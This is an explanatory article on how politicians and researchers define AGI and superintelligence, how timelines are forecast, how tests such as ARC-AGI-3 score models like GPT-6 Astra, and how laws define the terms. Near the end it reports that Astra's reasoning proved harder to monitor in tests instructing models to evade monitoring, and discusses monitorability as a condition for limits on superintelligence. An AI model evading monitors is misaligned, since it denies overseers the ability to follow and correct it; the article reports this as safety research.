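# AGI timelines in politics: what governments mean by machines smarter than people, and when experts expect them

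## What do "AGI", "superintelligence" and "timeline" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that would match or exceed people at most or all tasks they do by thinking. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a hypothetical AI that would greatly exceed the best human minds in nearly every domain. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Politicians now use these terms in hearings, bills and election campaigns, but the field has no agreed definition of AGI or superintelligence, and expert forecasts of their arrival differ by decades.

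AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, describes as systems for specific applications such as playing strategic games, translating or recognising images. A narrow system can be far better than any person at its one job. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not have played bridge. Breadth and level of ability are therefore separate, and AGI requires both. The language models behind today's chatbots are much broader than Deep Blue, but whether they are broad enough for AGI depends on which tests and scoring schemes one accepts.

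Two official terms are easily confused with "AGI" and "superintelligence" but have different meanings. In European Union law, "general-purpose AI" means a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, whether or not it matches people at them. The US executive branch has used "super intelligence", in two words, for AI of every kind since an order of 29 September 2026.

### Where the words come from

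The oldest of these ideas set the bar highest. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. Such a machine could therefore design a better one, which could design a better one again, and Good named the result an "intelligence explosion". The current name for the mechanism is recursive self-improvement. Good even tried to put a price on his machine. The philosopher Huw Price recalled, in a submission that appears in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), that Good took the economist John Maynard Keynes as his benchmark for productive brainpower, citing an estimate that Keynes had been worth 100 thousand million pounds to the economy. (MIRI,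 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the long-term risks of AI.)

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would each destabilise relations between armed states. He wrote the paper at the University of Maryland for a nanotechnology conference that METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, dates to November 1997. Gubrud used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human intelligence. They need not be conscious. He argued that states have always been limited in how fast they can arm and fight because people get tired, make mistakes and resist being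 herded into senseless wars, and he worried that a fully automated war machine would remove this limit. The term has since returned to international security research with *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, which RAND, an American policy research institute, published in September 2025.

The founders of AI aimed at general intelligence from the start and promised it early. Herbert Simon, one of them, predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. By the 1990s such promises had embarrassed the field. Most researchers worked on separate problems such as speech recognition, and "AI" came to mean that work. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg (later a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind)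 reinvented the term "AGI" and brought it into use as a name for the original goal.

The current meaning of "superintelligence" comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the word for any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. A biologically enhanced person could meet that definition, but in politics the word nearly always refers to machines.

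### Why matching people and surpassing them are different claims

The National Science and Technology Council defined general AI as behaviour "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks", but did not specify which person. A machine as good as the average adult at everything would be worse at accounting than an ordinary accountant and worse at translation than an ordinary translator. A machine as good as the best specialist in each field would be more capable overall than any individual, since nobody is both the best accountant and the best translator, but it would not beat the best specialist at anything. People call both of these AGI. Superintelligence has to exceed the best specialists by a wide margin, so neither machine would qualify.

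*Nanotechnology and International Security* contains an early version of the argument that the distinction between AGI and superintelligence will not matter for long. A computer that reasons as well as a person could work without breaks and have direct access to databases and calculating hardware. Its owners could make as many copies as factories allow, whereas educating a human expert takes about twenty years. Electronic components also pass signals about a million times faster than neurons. Gubrud concluded that to reproduce human intelligence is "probably to surpass human capability". He doubted that machines would ever pause at the human level, because he expected their strengths to develop unevenly.

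The argument is good, but it mostly establishes an advantage in speed, stamina and number. A thousand tireless copies of a competent engineer would be an enormous asset, but they might not have ideas that no human engineer could have. Good's intelligence explosion is supposed to produce machines that do. The National Science and Technology Council thought it "far from certain" that explosive growth was likely or even possible, and considered it just as plausible that machine intelligence would keep rising gradually after passing the human level. Predicting AGI in a given year and superintelligence shortly after therefore involves two forecasts, and the second depends on whether that growth would be explosive or gradual.

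Writers on security often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" to mean the same thing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, begins a definition with the words "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" and then gives essentially Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. If an officer who learned the term there heard a company promise AGI by 2030, the officer would think the company meant superintelligence, even if it meant a system as capable as a good office worker.

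### What a timeline is

A careful forecaster does not know which year AGI will arrive, so the forecast is a spread of probability over many years. Newspapers tend to reduce this timeline to a single year. F(t) is the probability that AGI has arrived by the end of year t. F never falls over time, and it need not reach 100%, because AGI may never come. The median is the year in which F reaches 50%.

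Take two invented forecasters, Vera and Tom, at the end of 2026.

| AGI by the end of | Vera | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3% | 30% |
| 2036 | 50% | 50% |
| 2046 | 90% | 60% |
| 2100 | 99% | 80% |

Vera and Tom would both tell a journalist "2036", their median estimate for AGI. Vera thinks researchers still have several hard problems to solve and that each will take years. Tom thinks present methods will either succeed soon or stop producing progress, in which case he has little idea what comes next. If a minister asked how likely AGI is during her three years in office, Vera would say 3% and Tom would say 30%.

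They will also react differently if time passes without AGI. Suppose 2029 ends without it and neither has learned anything else. Vera had given AGI a 3% chance of arriving by then, so her median barely moves. Tom had given it 30%. Of his remaining 70 percentage points, 40 lie after 2046, so his median moves more than a decade later. He reasoned correctly from his initial beliefs, although people often mock forecasters for this kind of change.

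Surveys add two complications. First, some publish conditional forecasts, such as the median year assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Tom gives that an 80% chance, so his conditional probability for any earlier year is his original one divided by 80%. It reaches 50% when the original reaches 40%, which is around 2033 if his probability rises evenly between 2029 and 2036. This makes his median three years earlier, though his beliefs haven't changed. Second, a group median is the middle answer among the respondents, and it may be a year that nobody chose. If half a panel says 2030 and the other half says 2090, the median is 2060.

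### What has to happen for AGI to "arrive"

A predicted date is useful only if readers know which event it refers to. "Arrival" can mean that one developer has a system in the laboratory that meets the chosen definition, perhaps in secret and at great expense. It can also mean that firms and public agencies routinely use such systems, or that wages, employment and output have clearly changed because of them.

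Years can separate these events. Self-driving cars succeeded in competitions run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in the 2000s. In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council was still describing how the Department of Transportation would create test beds for them, and any large effect on people who drive for a living was further off. General AI could spread faster because, as Gubrud noted, software needs no schooling. But the supply of chips and electricity, liability law, and the time organisations take to change how they work could slow it. Nobody has seen an AGI deployed, so any estimate of the lag is a guess.

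Different parts of a government need different dates. A defence ministry has reason to care about when the technology is first demonstrated in a laboratory, since a single stolen copy might be enough to do harm. A labour ministry has more time, because its concern is the later effect on the economy. Two experts who say 2030 and 2045 may agree, if one is predicting the laboratory demonstration and the other the economic effect.

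### The White House in 2016

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of workshops on AI, including one on safety and control. It then asked the public for comments and received 161, which differed widely. Stephen Smith, for the researchers' association AAAI, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about "superintelligent AI", while Manuel Beltran of Boeing saw "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" in AGI.

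In its October 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council sided with the sceptics on timing. It wrote that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", and described this as the consensus of private-sector experts. According to the covering letter, machines with broad intelligence comparable to that of humans were "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before late 2036.

The evidence in the report was less settled than that. A footnote gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to "centuries from now". A later passage, which MIRI excerpted, cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. Those respondents could agree with the covering letter only if they placed nearly all of that probability in the four years after 2036. It is hard to find a consensus in these predictions, which the council warned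 were highly uncertain.

It argued from this distant date that long-term concerns about "super-intelligent General AI" should have "little impact on current ...". The sensible near-term measures were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified: deal with present risks to safety, security and privacy, and pay for some research on the longer term. President Obama reasoned similarly in an interview with the magazine *Wired*. He thought it somewhat prudent to have benchmarks that would show general intelligence coming, and thought that over "three decades, five decades" later generations would be able to see it and work out what to do. Both arguments depend on the time available, so someone who shared Tom's 30% estimate for the next three years could not have made Obama's argument.

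The White House report noted that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to the report's tone in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). He thought AI was better compared to the appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain, and he suspected that the officials knew they were understating its impact and did not want to alarm the public.

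### The Senate in May 2023

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on AI on 16 May 2023. By then ChatGPT had been public for about six months, and several senators had tried it. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry's claims; and Christina Montgomery of IBM.

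The official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows a narrower disagreement between Altman and Marcus over AGI than the clash people remember. Marcus said "We're not that close to artificial general intelligence" and offered a figure, "maybe let's say it's 50 years", that was more a placeholder than a forecast. He had just said that nobody knew whether the effect on jobs would take 10 years or 100. Altman gave no date. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the road to AGI "may take a long time. I'm not sure."

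They disagreed, however, about work. Altman said that GPT-4, his company's newest model, was good at "tasks, not jobs", and that future jobs would be better than today's. Marcus expected AGI, whenever it came, to replace a large fraction of human jobs, and he warned that new professions might not appear as they had after earlier inventions. Altman agreed that very powerful systems would change work, but he was more optimistic that people would find new things to do. Part of the difference is that Altman began with GPT-4, which was already on sale, while Marcus was talking about AGI, which did not exist.

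The senators had trouble with the vocabulary too. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier remark that "superhuman machine intelligence" was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. When pressed, Altman said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" in many different ways, but he did not elaborate.

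Their uncertainty about when AGI would arrive made little difference to what they asked for. Altman wanted a new agency to license the most capable models. Marcus, who had mentioned 50 years, wanted a safety review before any wide release and an agency with the power to recall products. Seven years earlier, the White House had treated a distant date as a reason to leave general AI out of current policy. Marcus wanted regulation even if AGI was far off, because most of the harms he listed, including persuasive falsehoods, bad medical advice and manipulated elections, did not require it.

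Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a statute should define the thing it regulates. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be based on the computing power used to build a model, but one based on what the model can do would be more accurate. Ossoff asked which abilities he meant. Altman first offered to write to the senator's office, then named two: changing a person's behaviour or beliefs, and helping to create novel biological agents. A machine could have either ability without being generally intelligent.

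## How could anyone tell that a machine is smarter than people?

Examiners can test for the two abilities that Altman named to Senator Ossoff, which is an advantage for a legislator. Whether a model can help someone create a biological agent is a hard question, but experts can roughly agree on what would count as a yes. They have no such agreement about intelligence in general. Since 1950, researchers have proposed several kinds of test that differ in what the machine has to do and which people it has to match, so the same machine can pass one and fail another.

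### Imitation, and a measure without people

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

The Turing test requires no theory of intelligence, because judges can ask about whatever they care about, such as chess, grief or long division. But it measures resemblance to a person, so a machine that could multiply ten-digit numbers instantly would have to hide that ability to pass. Judges are also easy to mislead. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, tested several language models. Judges took OpenAI's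 GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who uses internet slang, and a little over a third of the time without those instructions. Hardly anyone concluded from the higher figure that GPT-4.5 was AGI.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took people out of the definition altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a sum:

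Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent π is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything observed so far. An environment μ is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, as a video game does. E is the set of all environments that a computer could run and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

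Suppose there are only two environments, whose shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long, giving them weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns a reward of 0.8 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other scores 0.100. An agent that earns 0.4 in the simpler environment and the full 1.0 in the more complex one scores lower, at 0.081.

Nobody can calculate Υ. Finding the shortest program for an environment would mean running every shorter program to check whether it does the same job, and some of those programs never stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that will run forever. Researchers can therefore only estimate Υ from a sample of environments. K, the length of the shortest program, also depends on the programming language, and the choice of language matters most for the short programs, which count most towards the score. Jan Leike and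 Hutter showed in 2015 that with an unhelpful language even Hutter's theoretically ideal agent scores close to the minimum. Nobody knows the average adult's score either, so a government could not use Υ to tell whether a machine had exceeded it.

### Comparing machines with people, ability by ability

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to comparing machines with people. They rate systems by breadth and performance. An "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches the median of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system beats everyone. They define superintelligence as a superhuman system with full breadth. They rated Deep Blue a virtuoso narrow system and ChatGPT an emerging AGI, and judged that nobody had yet built a competent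 AGI.

These levels are useful because a politician who hears "AGI" can ask which one the speaker means. The comparison group is demanding, however, since "skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question. Morris and colleagues also left others to choose the tasks and decide how many a general system must cover, so two laboratories could put the same model on different levels without either making a mistake.

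*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To choose the tasks for testing this, they used a list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by analysing which human test results rise and fall together. Ten abilities are worth 10 points each, so a model that equals the well-educated adult at everything scores 100.

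| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The most informative row is memory storage, where both models scored zero. Neither could keep what it learned in one conversation and use it weeks later, which any new employee can do. A person who couldn't do this would need constant help, however good they were at mathematics, yet the zero lowers a model's total by only 10 points. The equal weights are a convention. If storing memories counted for 30 points and the other abilities shared the remaining 70, GPT-5 would drop from 57 to 44. Hendrycks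 and colleagues recognized that a respectable total could hide a severe weakness. They also warned that developers can disguise such a weakness, for example by letting a model reread a very long transcript instead of remembering it.

A further difficulty with borrowing from human psychology is that a machine can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another. In people the abilities tend to go together, which is why a few short tests predict so much about a person. GPT-5, for example, lacks the long-term memory that a child with the same mathematical ability would have.

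### Paid work, and speed of learning

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Some researchers have adopted similar definitions, including Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Their definition requires a system to do most economically valuable work "at or above human level". It emphasizes measured performance of tasks and leaves out autonomy. A system that did an auditor's work well but needed an auditor to supervise it might therefore meet RAND's definition but not OpenAI's.

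An economic definition suits a finance ministry, and it's hard to fake in the long run because customers stop paying for bad work. But it leaves unclear whether "most" means most tasks, most hours or most wages, and each of these changes a great deal if plumbing and nursing count. The total also changes over time, because when software makes a kind of work nearly free, people stop paying for it and it drops out. OpenAI's own test, GDPval (2025), takes tasks from 44 occupations and has experienced professionals compare a model's output with a human's without knowing which is which. The tasks are self-contained desk work, so GDPval covers only part of what the charter describes.

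François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, objected to all tests of skill in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a developer can train a system to do almost any fixed task well, given enough practice data, and that this skill is little evidence of how the system would handle a task nobody prepared it for. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns limited experience into new skill. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, similarly defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

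Its tests, the ARC-AGI series, consist of puzzles that people can manage without special knowledge. In the first two versions, the test-taker had to work out the rule that turned one coloured grid into another. The third, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score on each level is the human's number of actions divided by the machine's, squared, with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and a machine needs 100, the machine gets 1%.

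The score therefore depends on which person the machine is compared with. According to The Decoder, the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, describes the baseline as the median among players who finished the level, excluding those who gave up, from tests on about 500 members of the public. Suppose the second-best player needs 10 actions, and the median player and the machine each need 15. The machine scores 44% against the second-best player and 100% against the median player. When ARC Prize reports that humans solve 100% of the games, it means that at least one person solved each game. Each participant attempted about nine games in a session, so the figure describes the group's combined results.

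The best model scored 0.37% at the launch. ARC Prize and Duke University also found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had written it a special program, but 0% on an unfamiliar one, which illustrates Chollet's point about skill and intelligence.

### Why there is no single crossing point

If AGI is judged on five tasks, and a machine overtakes the chosen people at them in 2022, 2025, 2026, 2032 and 2041, then someone who defines AGI as matching people at most tasks will date it to 2026, while someone who requires all five will date it to 2041. By then the machine will have been ahead at the first task for nineteen years, and may be very far ahead. Gubrud expected this kind of unevenness in 1997. Because of it, a machine that meets an "all tasks" definition of AGI could already look like a superintelligence in most fields. A machine can also transform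 mathematics while it still fails at the work of a competent office manager.

The expected dates also depend on how reliable the machine must be. If a job has 20 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. A machine may therefore be shown to do a task years before anyone would leave it alone to do it. For this reason, forecasters state a success rate when they use time horizons, which express a model's ability as a length of human working time. Success rates also rise when a model is allowed more attempts. On a test of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can recognise a correct answer.

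People rarely calculate what it costs for a human to do the same task as a machine. ARC Prize paid its players $115 for 90 minutes plus $5 per completed game, or about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. It also calculated that the energy a brain uses in that time would cost 0.6 cents as electricity. A machine can therefore cost less than the person's wage but far more than the brain's energy, and both comparisons are valid.

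### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra has since followed, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *AI #197*, thought it was smarter but in many ways less useful. The first Astra is still the best test case because so many people publicly disagreed about it. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and claimed that it was AGI.

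ARC Prize had in fact recorded two sets of scores, with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it the game, returns its moves and manages what it can remember. The foundation varied the model's reasoning effort as well, and recorded these scores and total costs, here to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
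|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

In the standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it has written. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to keep the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. This affected the score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at full effort.

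There is disagreement over which score should count as Astra's. The argument started in July over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed that score to the test conditions and reported that Sol reached 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and its history condensed. Chollet largely accepted the point. In a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that a harness built for the benchmark is off limits, but that general settings available to every customer are fair if the developer reports them along with the cost. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should manage in the standard harness, and uses that harness to compare companies.

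Astra's 99.9% seems a fair description of what a customer can get from it, and the human players could also remember their reasoning between moves. But the score is a poor basis for measuring progress if the older model, Sol, took a harder version of the test. OpenAI printed the 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. In the standard harness, the score still rose remarkably, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

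At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games, and it acknowledged that it had been wrong. It still declined to call Astra AGI, having said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof. The games are small and have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most real-world problems.

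ARC Prize describes its tests as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so they can reveal a shortfall but can't prove that a machine has reached AGI. A machine that passes may still fall short in ways the designers didn't test. People may understandably suspect that the standard keeps changing. Such tests also stop being useful quickly. ARC-AGI-3 lasted six months, and Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. They also observe that test questions leak into the data models learn from.

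The other definitions do not settle the question. A weaker model has already won Turing's game, so it would add little, and nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's sum. On Hendrycks's scale, Astra would surely get full marks for mathematics, but it is less clear whether it would score anything for storing memories. OpenAI gave it an experimental way to keep notes and search its earlier work when a session grows too long, which is close to the workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues refuse to count as memory. Without the points for storing memories, Astra could not score above 90.

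Astra rates highly on Morris's levels for one result in mathematics, but its other results can't yet be rated. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this to 240, and Astra helped to bring it down to 186, which is work beyond nearly every living mathematician. In the same announcement, the company reported that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 40.9% on its internal data science tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, below the 65.0% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These percentages don't show how Astra ranks among skilled adults. A data scientist might score 30% or 95% on the internal test, and a few hundred would have to take it before Astra could be compared with them.

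The definition in OpenAI's charter should be the easiest to test, since the company both wrote it and sells the product. The news site EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for Astra, so Brockman's claim lacked the evidence most relevant to that definition.

Marcus, who had offered the Senate a figure of 50 years, answered Brockman on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model impressive and, by several accounts, a genuine advance. He was pleased that it built explicit symbolic descriptions of the games, an approach he had long recommended. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and nobody outside the company knew. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and games, and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

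He also wanted to see it try the ten tasks from his 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. As far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. The objection about robustness is serious, and consistent with the uneven scores that OpenAI itself published. The bet is weaker evidence, because the ten tasks include writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. Most people who have ever lived would fail those, so they are closer to a test for superintelligence than for a machine that matches a well-educated adult.

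Astra has not been shown to be AGI under any definition that would matter to a labour ministry or a treasury. But it learned games it had never seen faster than most of the people who finished them, so it is no longer well described as good only at narrow things.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which discusses a later threshold. It proposes that AI companies agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", because even a perfectly well-intentioned machine might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. In a post that NDTV Profit (2026)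 reproduced, Altman added that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

A limit on machine intelligence requires a way to measure it. OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, and calls it "our closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure the week before in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

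Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point they assign a probability to every token that might come next. An examiner takes text that the model did not see in training and notes the probability p that it gave to each token that actually followed. For N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

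perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a text begins "The nurse prepared" and continues "a dose of insulin". One model gives those last four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Its log-perplexity is 1.15 and its perplexity is 3.16, so its average uncertainty per word is about the same as in a choice among three equally likely words. A better model gives the same four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, for a log-perplexity of 0.80 and a perplexity of 2.24.

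Pachocki used losses measured on OpenAI's internal code because the company relies on those figures most. He put GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began to appear with a model at about 0.76. If these figures are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with that model.

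He makes a good argument for the measure. Benchmarks are useful only for models within a certain range of ability. Today's tests would be too hard for GPT-2, and the tests of its time were too easy by GPT-4. Perplexity can still rank models across all those years, and anyone who tracks it doesn't have to guess in advance which new ability to test for. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, also thought the measure was a much better basis for pacing development than computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers. Several laws use computing power alone as their trigger.

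Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word, has no built-in human benchmark. People don't read by assigning probabilities to 100,000 tokens, so researchers have to estimate human perplexity indirectly, from games in which people guess or bet on the next word. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that people did worse than even relatively small language models that no one considered intelligent. If perplexity were a direct comparison with humans, machines would have surpassed us years ago, before they could hold a sensible conversation. Perplexity can rank models against each other, but to say where a model stands "relative to people", OpenAI would still need another human comparison, and would have to choose the people and the tasks.

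Pachocki himself listed four other problems: companies train on different data, they test on different texts, lower perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task people care about, and the measure misses improvements made after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to reason step by step before it answers. OpenAI's own graph illustrates the last problem. As thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have registered almost none of that progress.

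The last of the four is that no one knows how low the score can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, so perfect prediction is impossible. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. How much a model has improved depends on the lowest possible score. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23% of the model's avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.50, but 55% if it is 0.65.

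Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested reporting the loss in bits per byte of text, which would partly fix the comparison between companies. Suppose one model splits a 12-byte phrase into four tokens with an average loss of 0.9, and another splits it into three with an average of 1.2. Their log-perplexities differ, but both give the whole phrase the same probability, and both score 0.43 bits per byte. Microsoft has already published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. That figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft splits text the same way and OpenAI lent it the test set. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted that, but he questioned whether lower perplexity had caused the mathematical breakthroughs, since everything else about the models was improving at the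 same time. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected more simply that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, as summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

The condition for passing the first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, for instance by reading its written reasoning. OpenAI has a pressing reason for concern, because it found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that told the models to evade monitoring. This part of the proposal makes more sense than the language about being smarter than people, because a developer can test whether its monitors work without first defining intelligence. But the post does not specify where the first limit should be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed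 out that it also leaves open who would check on the companies and what would happen to one that broke the rules.

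## How do laws, executive orders and contracts define it?

Unlike OpenAI's proposal, which would bind only the companies that joined it, a statute binds everyone. One bill now before the US Congress would punish some violations of a ban on superintelligence with up to 20 years in prison, so developers would need to know which systems the ban covers. Some legal definitions compare machines with people, which raises all the difficulties researchers have with that comparison. Others are based on the computation used to train a model, or the money its developer has, rather than on human intelligence.

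### A law about AGI that does not define it

Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual US defence policy law, uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" four times, but its list of definitions covers only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". The section took effect on 18 December 2025 and orders the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to chair it, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under the title *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

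An earlier Senate bill, S. 2604, defined AGI and would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, the definition covered systems "potentially matching or exceeding human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The enacted section has the same co-chairs and deadlines and similar duties, but it omits "General" from the committee's name, the definition of AGI, and the suggestion that the Pentagon might pay for AGI through purchase commitments or loan guarantees.

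Readers have had to find a definition elsewhere. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, under which AGI can match or exceed people "across any task". In the earlier five-task example, changing "most" to "any" moves the date from 2026 to 2041.

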